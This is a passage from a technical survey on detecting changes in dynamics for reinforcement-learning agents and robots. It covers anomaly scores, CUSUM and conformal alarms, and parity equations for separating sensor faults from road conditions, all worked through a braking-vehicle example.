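If the policy always brakes fully at 15 m and 12 m/s, a next speed of 11.7 m/s is unusual for that state. A detector can use this only if it considers distance and speed together, whereas DEXTER and DEEDEE score each variable separately and average the results. Even a joint detector fails if the action depends on something the detector doesn't receive, such as the passenger's comfort setting. The vehicle would then brake sometimes gently and sometimes hard from the same distance and speed, so a next speed of 11.7 m/s would be normal on both roads.

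Adding the command as one more series doesn't help, because full braking is a normal command. The score has to cover the state, the action and the next state jointly, as the nearest-neighbour method in Haider and colleagues' experiments did. The joint probability of the three is

p(s, a, s') = p(s, a) · P(s'|s,a)

The joint density of a state, action and next state is the density of the state and action times the density of the next state given that state and action. The first factor is small when the state and action were rare in training, and the second is small when the outcome is surprising for that state and action. An anomaly score based on a density or distance for all three variables combines the two factors, so a high score could come from a wet road or from a speed that the vehicle never reached in training. Distinguishing these causes requires an estimate of the second factor,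 which is a transition model.

### Scores computed from the policy

In 2019, Sedlmeier and colleagues published an early practical detector for reinforcement learning that used the agent's uncertainty about its estimates of how good each action is. This uncertainty tends to be high in states that the agent rarely met in training. They tested the detector in a small grid world where the agent had to find a path. Like disagreement among an ensemble's networks, this uncertainty can reveal unfamiliar states, but it can't reveal that a road is wet if the distance and speed are still familiar.

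The same limit applies to any score computed from a frozen policy's inputs, internal activations or outputs, because the road affects the policy's calculations only through the sensor readings. The score on a wet road is the same as on a dry one until the readings differ, and after that it rises only if the new readings look unusual.

Much of the recent work on such scores concerns robot arms that learned from human demonstrations, where a reward often isn't available. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine scores on these policies. The best one estimates density. A network learns to transform observations from successful runs into standard Gaussian noise, and the score is the squared length of the transformed observation. It averages about n for an ordinary observation with n variables and tends to be larger for an unusual one. Random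 network distillation trains one network to imitate a second, random one on normal observations and actions. The score is the imitation error, which is larger on data unlike those in training. A simpler score is the distance from an observation to the nearest of 64 cluster centres.

The density score took about 0.04 seconds per step. A competing method that samples 256 action plans per step and measures how much successive plans disagree took 1.45 seconds, too slow for the real robot. Xu and colleagues took the best score in each setting and found that the average of the detection rate for failures and the pass rate for successes was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because nobody knows in advance which score will be best.

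The tests included raising a camera by 10 cm during the run, crumpling a towel, replacing it with one of a new colour and having a person pull it away. None changed a physical parameter such as load or friction. On the real robot, with thresholds calibrated under training conditions, most methods sometimes flagged nearly every run in the altered scenes, including successful ones.

Several newer monitors are for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands:

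- *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the distance of the policy's last-layer activations from their normal range with a check that successive action plans agree. It needs no examples of failure.
- *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a case where the policy grasps a bowl correctly but puts it where the plate stood in training. The score crossed its threshold before the task failed.
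- Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, train a small classifier on the policy's activations just before failures. On unseen tasks, its stated limits on missed failures and false alarms held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods.

These results concern new tasks, objects and positions, so they are weak evidence about changed dynamics. If the arm carried a hidden load, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, a monitor of this kind might raise an alarm only once the arm sagged visibly, probably later than a monitor that compares the commanded movement with the actual one. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, criticise existing monitors for ignoring the future consequences of the proposed action. Their monitor adds a predictor of those consequences, which takes the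 action as an input but forecasts signs of failure instead of the full next state.

### Rewards and value estimates

If the deployed system can measure reward, a monitor can test directly whether performance has dropped. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a test that treats the rewards of an episode as one vector. A simple average wastes information because some phases of an episode are much noisier than others, and rewards at nearby steps are correlated. The test therefore weights each step by the corresponding entry of 1ᵀΣ⁻¹, where 1 is a vector of ones and Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards, estimated from recorded normal episodes.

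Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and a change lowers both by 0.2. Their sum drops by 0.4 standard deviations. If each reward is instead weighted by the inverse of its variance, the less noisy reward gets 100 times as much weight and the sum drops by 2 standard deviations. If the rewards are normally distributed and fall by the same amount at every step, no test with the same false alarm rate detects the drop more often than one that thresholds this weighted sum.

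Greenberg and Mannor evaluated the weighted tests on three simulated control tasks, including Pendulum (balancing a pole upright). When they tripled the penalty for control effort in Pendulum, the weighted tests detected the change every time, while a test of the plain average missed it. This changes the reward but not the dynamics. Changes to the pole's length gave mixed results. With a shorter pole, the weighted test detected a drop in the steadiest rewards even when the average rose. With a longer pole, the steadiest rewards rose slightly while others fell, and the test performed poorly. Running the weighted test alongside two standard ones detected changes reasonably well in every scenario.

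The experiments used between 3,000 and 10,000 episodes of reference data, though 300 gave reasonable results on one task. The test can raise an alarm partway through an episode, but many of the changes take several episodes to detect. It therefore suits a warehouse robot that slowly loses efficiency, but not the braking vehicle, whose first unusual reward is the collision penalty.

Many agents also have a learned estimate V of the expected future reward, left over from training. The temporal-difference error compares this estimate before and after a step:

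δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, mention the temporal-difference error among the early signals for detecting drift. If the value function V is accurate and nothing has changed, the errors average zero. If the dynamics change and the policy's new value function is V', the expected sum of discounted errors over a run is V'(s₀) − V(s₀), because the intermediate values cancel. This is the change in the policy's expected discounted reward from the starting state s₀. Unlike most scores, the sum therefore has a sign. It would be negative if a wet road lowered the expected reward and positive if better tyres raised it.

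In practice, it would warn the vehicle too late. V was learned on dry roads, so it stays high for about the first half-second on the wet road, when the vehicle could still brake in time if the road were dry. V is also likely to be inaccurate near collisions, because a competent policy rarely experiences them.

### Comparing whole episodes as strings

Lee and Shim treat an episode as a string of symbols, one per state, and measure how much it differs from a reference string. One measure, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. If an agent normally visits cells A, B, C and D but slips and visits A, B, B, C and D, the distance is 1. The method then uses a statistical test to compare the distances from a batch of recent episodes with those from a normal batch.

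In a 5 × 5 maze, where each move goes sideways 20% of the time, Lee and Shim altered the transition probabilities at random and generated 1,000 episodes for each setting. Three of the ten measures detected the change in all eight cases, and the weakest detected it in five. None raised a false alarm. But the distance didn't indicate how much the dynamics had changed. In the first set of tests, the average Levenshtein distance was 2.65 with no change, 2.19 at the second of four noise levels and 3.05 at the third.

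The CartPole experiment provides little evidence about a frozen policy, because Lee and Shim trained a new network for each gravity and pole length. Two networks can behave differently even after training in the same environment, so the test may have detected the new policy rather than the changed dynamics. They also divided each of the four state variables into ten ranges, which can hide changes smaller than a range. The distance measure treats neighbouring ranges as no more alike than distant ones. The method is best suited to offline checks of logged episodes from tasks with few distinct states.

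### What each detector reads and can miss

The table applies to changes in dynamics. None of these detectors can reveal a dormant change.

| Detector | What it reads | Changes it can detect | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEXTER | Last ten states, each variable separately | Correlated disturbances, unusual levels or rhythms in a variable | Full braking that has the effect of normal gentle braking |
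| DEEDEE | Mean and similarity over the last ten states, each variable separately | Slow wandering and shifts in level | The same as DEXTER, and changes in pattern that leave both statistics alone |
| Density or distance of observations | The latest observations | Changes that carry the agent into unfamiliar states | The early steps of a change that begins in familiar states |
| Distance over state, action and next state | One full transition | A changed response to an action | Small changes, and it cannot separate changed dynamics from unfamiliar states |
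| Value uncertainty | The current state | Changes that lead to states rare in training | A wet road while distance and speed are still familiar |
| Monitors for robot-arm policies | Images, the policy's activations or its planned actions | Changes that make the scene unfamiliar or the plans erratic | A hidden load while the scene and the plans look normal |
| Weighted reward test | Rewards in recent episodes | Changes that lower reward in many steps | Harm that arrives as one final penalty |
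| Temporal-difference error | State, reward, next state and value estimate | Changes that lower expected reward | Danger that the value estimate reflects only when it is too late |
| Edit distance | State sequences of whole episodes | Changes in the agent's usual route | Changes within one range of a variable, and anything that needs an alarm during the episode |

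## Turning scores into an alarm

An engineer has to choose a rule for when a score triggers an alarm, whether the score comes from a dynamics model, a window of states or the policy's own activations. The simplest rule is a threshold on each step's score. Statisticians call this a Shewhart chart, after Walter Shewhart, whose charts for industrial quality control date from the 1920s and 1930s.

### Why a threshold on single steps fails

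At 10 steps per second, the braking vehicle's monitor makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If the score exceeds the threshold on 1 normal step in 1,000, the monitor raises 36 false alarms an hour, and the operator will soon switch it off.

Raising the threshold slows detection. Let z be the residual in standard deviations, positive when the vehicle is faster than predicted. During full braking, z averages 0 on a dry road and 2 on a wet one, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 steps needs a threshold of about 3.1, which 14% of wet steps exceed, so the average wait for an alarm is about 7 steps. A rate of 1 in 100,000 needs a threshold of about 4.3, which only 1.2% of wet steps exceed, so the average wait is 85 steps, or 8.5 seconds, while the vehicle hits the obstacle after 1.55 seconds.

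A per-step rule ignores evidence that builds up over several steps. Suppose five successive values of z are 1.8, 2.3, 1.6, 2.4 and 2.1. Each is unremarkable on a dry road, but the chance of five values adding up to at least 10.2 there is about 3 in a million. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call this weakness information loss in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of methods for detecting changes in streaming data. They also note that the Shewhart chart is the best rule for catching a change at the step on which it occurs. That suits a change that is obvious at once, such as a wheel falling off. Nasvytis and colleagues criticise earlier reinforcement-learning detectors, including the ensemble of Haider and colleagues, for judging each step's score in isolation.

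### From the likelihood ratio to CUSUM

Suppose the engineer knows the probability density of the score under the training dynamics, f₀, and its density after the change, f₁. The ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) measures how much more likely a score x is under the changed dynamics than under the training dynamics. Its logarithm, ℓ, is positive when x is more likely after the change and negative when x is less likely. If the scores are independent, the evidence that a change began at step k and has lasted until step n is the sum ℓ_k + … + ℓ_n.

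The onset k is unknown, so the rule uses the value of k that gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. No search is necessary, because the best onset at step n is either the best one at step n−1 or a fresh start. This gives the recursion

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ_n), with W₀ = 0

and the alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h. E. S. Page published this procedure in 1954, and it is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

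For a normally distributed score whose mean shifts by μ standard deviations, ℓ = μz − μ²/2. For the wet road μ = 2, so ℓ = 2z − 2. An average dry step lowers the sum by 2, but never below zero, and an average wet step raises it by 2. If the first six wet steps give z = 1.4, 2.9, 1.1, 2.6, 2.2 and 3.0, the sum goes 0.8, 4.6, 4.8, 8.0, 10.4, 14.4. A single reading of 2.9 on a dry road would raise the sum from zero to 3.8, and two average dry steps would return it to zero.

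### Two working rules

The average run length is the expected number of steps between false alarms when nothing has changed. For CUSUM it is at least e^h.

The proof is short. For every possible onset, multiply together the likelihood ratios from that step to the present. If nothing has changed, each ratio averages 1, and so does each product. Now add up the products for all onsets and call the total R. After n steps R has n terms and averages n, so it grows by 1 per step on average. If an alarm goes off when R first reaches A, then the average value of R at the alarm equals the average number of steps before it. R is at least A at that moment, so the average wait is at least A too. The CUSUM statistic is the logarithm of the largest single product in R, which can't reach A before R does. CUSUM with h = log A therefore waits at least as long. (R is also used as an alarm statistic in its own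 right, under the name Shiryaev–Roberts.)

The detection delay is the number of steps from onset to the first alarm. After onset, W rises on average by D per step, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, so the delay is about h/D. For a normal score whose mean shifts by μ standard deviations, D = μ²/2.

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces how statisticians proved that this trade-off is the best possible. Gary Lorden (1971) defined the delay as the average for the worst possible onset and the worst possible data before it. He showed that when γ is large, no rule with an average run length of at least γ can have a worst-case delay much shorter than log γ / D, and that CUSUM attains this limit. George Moustakides (1986) proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ when its threshold is set so that its average run length equals γ. Both results assume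 independent scores and known f₀ and f₁.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Going from one false alarm every 2.8 hours to one per year of continuous driving raises h from 11.5 to 19.6, and the delay on the wet road from about 6 steps to 10.

A requirement on the average run length alone still allows false alarms to be concentrated early on, as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm on the first step half the time, and otherwise after 200,000 steps, has an average run length of about 100,000. Rules based on R don't have this problem. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves, for a general family of such rules, that the chance of a false alarm within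 the first m steps is at most m/A. With A = 100,000, the chance in the first hour is at most 36%, which is still high enough to matter to an operator.

### How long the braking vehicle has to wait

With h = 11.5, the average run length is at least 100,000 steps, or about 2.8 hours. On the wet road D = 2, so the delay is about 6 steps, or 0.6 seconds. By then the vehicle has just passed the last point where it could have stopped, even with dry-road braking.

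The table gives the delay for other losses of grip, with the sum tuned to each loss in turn.

| Loss of grip | Shift per step (standard deviations) | D | Delay at h = 11.5 (steps) | End of the stop (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 144 | 22, stops safely |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 36 | 25, stops at the obstacle |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 23 | 20, hits it |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.28 | 9 | 17, hits it |
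| 50% | 2.0 | 2.00 | 6 | 16, hits it |

At the edge of the tolerated range, where full braking gives 4.8 m/s², the average delay is longer than the whole stop takes. At a 25% loss, the alarm comes, on average, after the collision. CUSUM is optimal under these ideal assumptions, so no other rule can do much better with the same data and false-alarm requirement.

Less noisy or earlier data can speed up detection. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, so halving the scatter cuts the delay to a quarter. At a 25% loss, that would mean 6 steps instead of 23. The vehicle could also gather evidence earlier by braking briefly before it needs to.

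Fine-tuning the threshold helps much less. The bound e^h is conservative, and David Siegmund's approximation gives an average run length of about 500,000 steps for the wet-road sum. Lowering h until the average is exactly 100,000 would shorten the detection delay by less than one step.

### CUSUM in reinforcement learning

**DEXTER+C.** Nasvytis and colleagues extended DEXTER, their window-based detector, with an alarm rule that needs no model of the changed scores. The rule replaces ℓ with the anomaly score minus its average on normal data. To set the threshold, they replay held-out normal episodes, record the highest sum in each, and take the level that only 1% of episodes exceed. Using whole episodes accounts for the correlation between neighbouring scores that overlapping ten-step windows cause.

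In the test where the agent observes only noise, the rule took 20 steps on average to detect one-step correlation and 28 to detect two-step correlation. The same rule applied to the ensemble of dynamics models never raised an alarm before the episode ended. On all ten minor disturbances of CartPole and Reacher, DEXTER+C took between 42 and 54 steps to raise an alarm. These delays are surprisingly similar, since the rule should respond faster to changes that move the score more. Judged by the tolerated range, these were nuisance alarms.

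The rule also has no slack, the amount that each normal step takes off the sum on average. In the wet-road CUSUM, ordinary driving keeps pulling the sum back to zero. In DEXTER+C, the average change on a normal step is zero, so the sum wanders and its typical height grows with the square root of elapsed time. The threshold is therefore valid only for episodes of the length used in calibration. With independent scores and 200-step episodes, a sum that was never restarted would cross the threshold after roughly 1,400 normal steps, a little over two minutes of driving. The printed algorithm also resets negative sums to zero in deployment but not during calibration. For independent scores, this would roughly double the false-alarm rate, from 1% of episodes to 2%.

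*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) applies CUSUM to the transition model itself. The agent keeps a learned dynamics model for each kind of environment it has met, and a separate sum for each model. At every step, it takes the probability that each model gives to the observed next state and reward, divides it by the probability that the current model gives, and adds the log of the result to that model's sum. When a sum passes the threshold, the agent switches to that model and its policy.

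The ratio depends on the action, so for the vehicle the sum changes only during hard braking, when the dry-road and wet-road models make different predictions. The average run length then counts only steps of hard braking, which are rare, so the threshold can be much lower. With h = 7.6, the vehicle would average at least 2,000 steps of hard braking, or about 100 emergency stops, between false alarms, and the detection delay on the wet road would fall to about 4 steps. An engineer could train the wet-road model on a skid pad. The sum would also keep its value between stops, which helps detect worn brakes but could mislead if the road has dried in the meantime.

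An extra sum detects changes that match no stored model. It compares the current model's probability for the observation with the probability it would give to an observation δ standard deviations from its mean, where δ is the smallest change worth detecting. For a single variable, the sum changes by ½(z² − δ²) per step, where z is the observation's distance from the mean in standard deviations. The bound e^h doesn't strictly apply to this sum, because the alternative changes with each observation instead of being a fixed distribution. This hardly matters in the experiments, where Alegre and colleagues set h to 100, corresponding to a nominal false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³.

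In tests on a simulated running robot, the changes included wind, joint faults and new target speeds, and for most of them the sum crossed even this threshold within a few steps. A disabled or reversed joint shifts the next state greatly, so D is large. For the wet road, where D = 2, a threshold of 100 would delay the alarm by 50 steps.

The detector never treated the wind as a new environment because, according to Alegre and colleagues, the wind barely changed the transitions and one policy did well with and without it. A detector should ignore changes that the agent can tolerate, but the simulation lemma shows that a change that barely alters the transitions can still be dangerous. After each switch, the method also waits until the networks in the new model's ensemble roughly agree. If the environment changes again during this warm-up period, the monitor has nothing reliable to compare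 it with.

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) monitors an agent that keeps learning. The agent's world model, DreamerV3, already computes a loss that measures how far its predictions are from what it observes. This loss drifts as the agent learns, so a fixed baseline would produce false alarms. Yang therefore uses a rolling baseline, standardising each value by the mean and standard deviation of the last 100 values, leaving out the most recent few. The detector receives one value every 100 frames and accumulates the standardised values with a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 8.

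Yang doubled gravity for a simulated walking robot, and in all three runs the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no earlier false alarm. The agent then discarded most of its old training data. The delay is short compared with the tens of thousands of frames an agent needs to relearn, but 200 steps would be 20 seconds for the vehicle. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence because the runs all started from the same trained agent and contained only about 1,000 monitored values before the change, while a sum with these settings should average at least 3,000 values between false alarms if the theory holds exactly. Yang tested the detector only on the gravity change. In the other experiments, which weakened the motors, Yang triggered the response at the known onset.

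A baseline computed from recent data also adapts to a slow fault, so the alarm can miss it. In Yang's setup, the average value in the window is about 55 values old. If the loss rises steadily by less than 0.009 standard deviations per value, each new value exceeds the baseline by less than the slack of 0.5, and the sum does not tend to grow. After 1,000 values, the loss could be 9 standard deviations higher without an alarm. For the vehicle, a similar rule on residuals from hard braking would miss a drop in deceleration from 6 to 3 m/s² if it were spread over more than about 220 hard-braking steps, or eleven emergency stops.

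A monitor whose baseline adapts can also miss modest sudden changes. A lasting jump of 0.8 standard deviations adds only about 7 to the sum before the baseline catches up. The threshold is 8, so the alarm would go off only if noise happened to add the rest. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work. When the policy and dynamics model are both frozen, learning doesn't shift the scores, so the monitor can keep a fixed baseline from training. For an agent that keeps learning, an engineer could run a second sum against a fixed reference and reset that reference only after a deliberate check.

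### What breaks the guarantees

The proof of the run-length bound requires each likelihood ratio to average 1 given everything that came before. Real residuals are often correlated, staying high or low for several steps, as on a bumpy stretch of road. If each error keeps half of the previous one, the variance of a long sum is about three times what it would be with independent errors of the same variance. By a rough calculation, a sum tuned for the 20% loss of grip would then raise a false alarm every few hundred steps instead of every 100,000 or more.

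Engineers can avoid this by modelling the correlation and accumulating only the part of each residual that can't be predicted from the previous one. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe work by Tze Leung Lai (1998) that extends the lower limit on the delay to dependent data by replacing D with the average evidence per step. In this example that average is a third of its former value, so the wet-road delay rises from 6 steps to about 17, which is after the collision. Ignoring the correlation would keep the alarm fast but cause constant false alarms.

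When the size of a change is unknown, it is safer to tune the sum for the smallest dangerous change. A sum tuned for the wet road has a slack of 1 standard deviation, so a loss of grip that shifts the residual by 0.8 standard deviations lowers the sum on average. It would take about 150 steps of hard braking to raise an alarm, compared with 36 for a sum tuned for that shift. A sum tuned for the 0.8 shift detects the wet road in about 9 steps, three more than the ideal.

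Lorden instead maximises over the size of the change as well as its onset. Under his bound, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky say is usually too pessimistic, the vehicle's threshold has to rise from 11.5 to about 15.4. The delay is then about 8 steps on the wet road and 48 at the edge of the tolerated range. The method has to search over all possible onsets at every step. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) reduces this work by estimating the size of the change from a window of recent data.

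Changes in operating conditions can cause false alarms, because CUSUM accumulates any persistent error, whatever its cause. On a 5% downhill slope that the dynamics model doesn't account for, the vehicle brakes 0.5 m/s² less than predicted, a shift of a third of a standard deviation. The sum tuned for the 20% loss would raise a false alarm after about 550 steps of hard braking, which is less than a minute. Passengers and warm brakes can have the same effect. These conditions would have little effect on a per-step threshold alarm, so an accurate dynamics model matters more with CUSUM.

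To avoid alarms inside the tolerated range, an engineer can treat its edge as the normal condition. The sum then compares a shift of 2 standard deviations with a shift of 0.8, and D falls from 2 to 0.72. The false-alarm guarantee now holds for every loss of grip up to 20%, but the delay on the wet road is 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 1.55 seconds.

### Alarms without a model of the scores

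Classical CUSUM needs f₀, but residuals are rarely normally distributed, especially in the tails, which determine the false-alarm rate. Distribution-free methods replace f₀ with ranks. At each step, the monitor computes a conformal p-value, the fraction of scores so far that are at least as high as the latest one, with ties broken at random. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, these p-values behave like independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

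A conformal martingale accumulates the evidence from the p-values as a betting stake, which starts at 1. At each step it multiplies the stake by a function of p that averages 1 for uniform p, such as 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, while one of 0.5 reduces it by about 30%. If nothing has changed, the stake's expected value stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, recommends martingales for deciding whether a whole stream still behaves as before, and ordinary conformal tests for finding individual outliers.

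The monitor can look for a change at an unknown time by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1, as CUSUM resets its sum to 0 whenever it falls below 0. With this bet, accurate p-values and the same threshold as before, the monitor would take about 8 steps to detect the wet road, 2 more than with full knowledge of both distributions.

Accurate p-values require a long normal record. With 19 earlier scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, which multiplies the stake by only 2.2. Scores from after the change also enter the record and make later ones look more normal. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that after T normal steps and ℓ changed ones, the p-value differs from its ideal value by at most ℓ/(T+ℓ), plus the error from estimating the normal distribution with T scores. Six wet steps after 10,000 dry ones shift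 it by at most 0.0006. After only 20 dry ones, they could shift it by 0.23, which would hide most of the evidence. A monitor can detect a road that was wet from the first metre only if its record starts with training data.

Two recent papers adapt the bet to harder conditions. *WATCH* (2025) builds it from weighted conformal p-values, whose weights can in principle correct for expected changes in the inputs, such as a vehicle driving faster on the same kind of road. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proposes a parameter-free version, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a betting rate.

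An e-process, which generalises the stake, is any non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed, whatever rule decides when to stop. An e-detector is similar, but its average can grow by 1 per step, like that of R. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) sets out the guarantees for each. If the monitor raises an alarm when an e-process reaches 1/α, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however long it runs. If it raises an alarm when an e-detector reaches A, the average run length is at least A, so false alarms can keep occurring, but at a limited rate.

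The stronger guarantee, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, makes detection slower. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* achieves it by giving each possible onset a weight. The weights sum to at most 1, so a late onset has a tiny weight and needs more evidence. Suppose the vehicle's road gets wet after 100 hours and the engineer allows a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. With the paper's suggested weights and the exact likelihood ratio, the evidence must reach about 24 instead of 11.5, and the delay doubles to about 12 steps. The longer delay may be worthwhile for a fleet in which every false alarm strands a passenger.

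These guarantees don't need a particular distribution, but the conformal ones still need exchangeable scores. Steps within a stop are not exchangeable, so an engineer could give each stop one score, such as its average residual, and bet on those scores. With 19 normal stops on record, it would then take at least four bad stops in a row to raise the stake above 20. That is fast enough to detect worn brake pads but too slow to detect a wet road on the first stop.

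## Telling changed dynamics from a sensor fault, and finding changes that stay hidden

A CUSUM alarm means the residuals have shifted, but it doesn't identify the cause. In the braking vehicle, a change in the road, the brakes or the speed sensor could cause the same shift. Other changes cause no shift until the vehicle uses the failed part. Better scores and thresholds don't help in either case, because the missing information isn't in the data. The engineer has to add a sensor or make the vehicle do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

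### The same residual from two causes

Suppose the speed sensor fails on a dry road and reads half the true speed. Full braking lowers the true speed by 0.6 m/s at each step but lowers the reading by only 0.3 m/s. The model predicts a drop of 0.6 m/s, so the residual is 0.3 m/s per step, the same as on the wet road. If the vehicle is already braking fully and keeps braking, it stops 3 m short of the obstacle on the dry road but hits it at 7.3 m/s on the wet road.

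The sensor fault can also cause a collision, because the policy brakes too late. Suppose the policy starts braking when its distance to the obstacle equals the dry-road stopping distance for the measured speed plus 3 m. At a reading of 6 m/s, it starts braking 6 m from the obstacle. The true speed is 12 m/s, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s, faster than on the wet road. Driving more slowly would help on the wet road, but the faulty sensor needs to be corrected or replaced.

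A small model shows why the speed readings can't separate the two causes. Let v be the true speed, u the brake command between 0 and 1, b the speed that full braking removes per step, and c the factor by which the sensor scales the speed. Then

v_{n+1} = v_n − b·u_n and y_n = c·v_n

where y is the reading. Multiplying the first equation by c gives

y_{n+1} = y_n − c·b·u_n

The speed readings depend on b and c only through their product. A healthy brake with a sensor whose output is halved has b = 0.6 and c = 0.5, while a worn servo with a healthy sensor has b = 0.3 and c = 1. Both products are 0.3, so no sequence of brake commands can distinguish the two cases from the speed readings alone.

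The wet road differs slightly from the worn servo because wet tyres can still deliver gentle braking in full. Braking at 1 m/s² should lower the reading by 0.1 m/s per step on a wet road and by 0.05 m/s with the halved sensor. The 0.05 m/s difference is a third of the usual scatter, so a test with a 1% error rate in each direction would need about 195 steps, and the vehicle would stop long before then.

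### What observations can and cannot determine

The same ambiguity exists in any linear system with state x, input u and reading y, where x_{n+1} = Ax_n + Bu_n and y_n = Cx_n. *An Interventional Perspective on Identifiability in Gaussian LTI Systems* (2023) gives the general form. For any invertible matrix P, the matrices

A' = PAP⁻¹, B' = PB, C' = CP⁻¹

produce the same readings from the same inputs. For the vehicle, P = ½ turns the system with the halved sensor into the one with the worn servo. It also turns a true starting speed of 12 m/s into 6 m/s.

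Observations determine only the probability of the next observation given the earlier observations and actions. That probability depends on both the transition model P(s'|s,a) and the observation mechanism p(o|s), so an engineer can separate the two only with outside knowledge. For a vehicle, this could be the sensor's scale, the true starting speed or a limit on how fast the vehicle can slow down.

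Systems with a finite number of hidden states have a similar limit. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that takes random actions and tries to learn the hidden states, the transitions and the observation probabilities from its record. The record determines the products of observation and transition matrices, up to an unknown change of coordinates like P. Under some conditions, the method can recover P if each state has its own set of observation probabilities across the relevant actions. States that share a set stay merged. Shaw and colleagues construct two systems that differ in their transitions between such states but give the same observations under every sequence of actions.

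*From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) proves that when two hidden states can look the same at a single step, infinitely many trajectories may not be enough to determine the hidden model. This holds even if the record contains enough information to predict every future observation. A monitor with a perfect predictive model can therefore still attribute a change to the wrong part of the system.

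Wibowo and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts on the left with probability 0.7. After a change, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera shows a mirrored image. The camera still shows it starting on the left 70% of the time, so the two changes cancel until the robot moves and its movements look mirrored. In a symmetrical room, reversed steering with a healthy camera would look the same, so the movements show that something has changed but not what. Wibowo and colleagues call identifying an unknown source from observed data an open problem and leave the question of when it is possible to future work.

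Control engineers have worked for decades on a narrower version of this problem, usually called fault isolation. They start with a list of possible faults and enough sensors to tell them apart.

### Evidence that separates the causes

A sensor fault often produces a jump when it begins. If the sensor starts halving its reading one step into the stop, when the model predicts 11.4 m/s, it reads 5.7 m/s, which is 38 standard deviations too low. Slowing down that fast would require braking at more than 60 m/s², ten times what the vehicle's tyres can supply. On a slippery road, the residual can't exceed 0.6 m/s per step apart from scatter, even with no grip at all.

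A monitor can discard this clue. A one-sided CUSUM counts only evidence that the vehicle is faster than predicted, so it ignores the huge drop, accumulates the 0.3 m/s residuals that follow, and reports a slippery road within a few steps. Keeping a second sum for the other direction, or at least logging every physically impossible residual, would preserve the clue.

A sensor fault produces no jump in the readings if the scale drifts slowly or if the fault is present from the first reading. There is also no jump if the sensor starts reading half the true value while the vehicle is parked, because the reading is zero either way.

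An independent second sensor is more dependable. The vehicle's radar measures distance to the obstacle, which shrinks by 1.17 m in the first step of full braking on a dry road. A speed sensor that reads half the true speed would give only 0.585 m. If the error in each radar reading has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the gap is about four standard deviations after one step. On the wet road, the radar and the speed sensor agree. This check assumes that the obstacle isn't moving and that the two sensors don't share a cause of failure, as the two guidance units on the Ariane 5 did.

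### Parity equations

A parity equation combines readings and commands so that the unknown true state cancels, leaving only noise when every part is healthy. The vehicle can use three of them. The first compares the speed sensor with the brake model:

r₁ = (y_{n+1} − y_n) + 0.6·u_n

The next compares the radar distance d with the speed sensor and doesn't use the brake model:

r₂ = (d_n − d_{n+1})/0.1 − (y_n + y_{n+1})/2

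The last compares the radar with the brake model over one second of full braking and doesn't use the speed sensor:

r₃ = (d_n − 2d_{n+5} + d_{n+10}) − 1.5

The 1.5 is the dry-road deceleration, 6 m/s², times the square of half a second. A different one of the three equations stays at zero for each cause.

| Cause | r₁: speed sensor and brakes | r₂: radar and speed sensor | r₃: radar and brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
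| Weaker braking | shifts | near zero | shifts |
| Wrong scale in the speed sensor | shifts | shifts | near zero |
| Wrong scale in the radar | near zero | shifts | shifts |

If all three equations shift, either two parts have failed or the cause isn't on the list. The pattern of shifts doesn't distinguish between a wet road, a worn servo and an unmodelled slope, since each weakens the braking and leaves the sensors working normally.

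The equations also differ in how quickly they can be used to detect a problem. A speed sensor that reads half the true speed shifts r₂ by four standard deviations after one step. The wet road shifts r₃ by only about three standard deviations after a full second, because the calculation subtracts noisy distances. During an emergency stop, the decision has to be based on r₁ and r₂.

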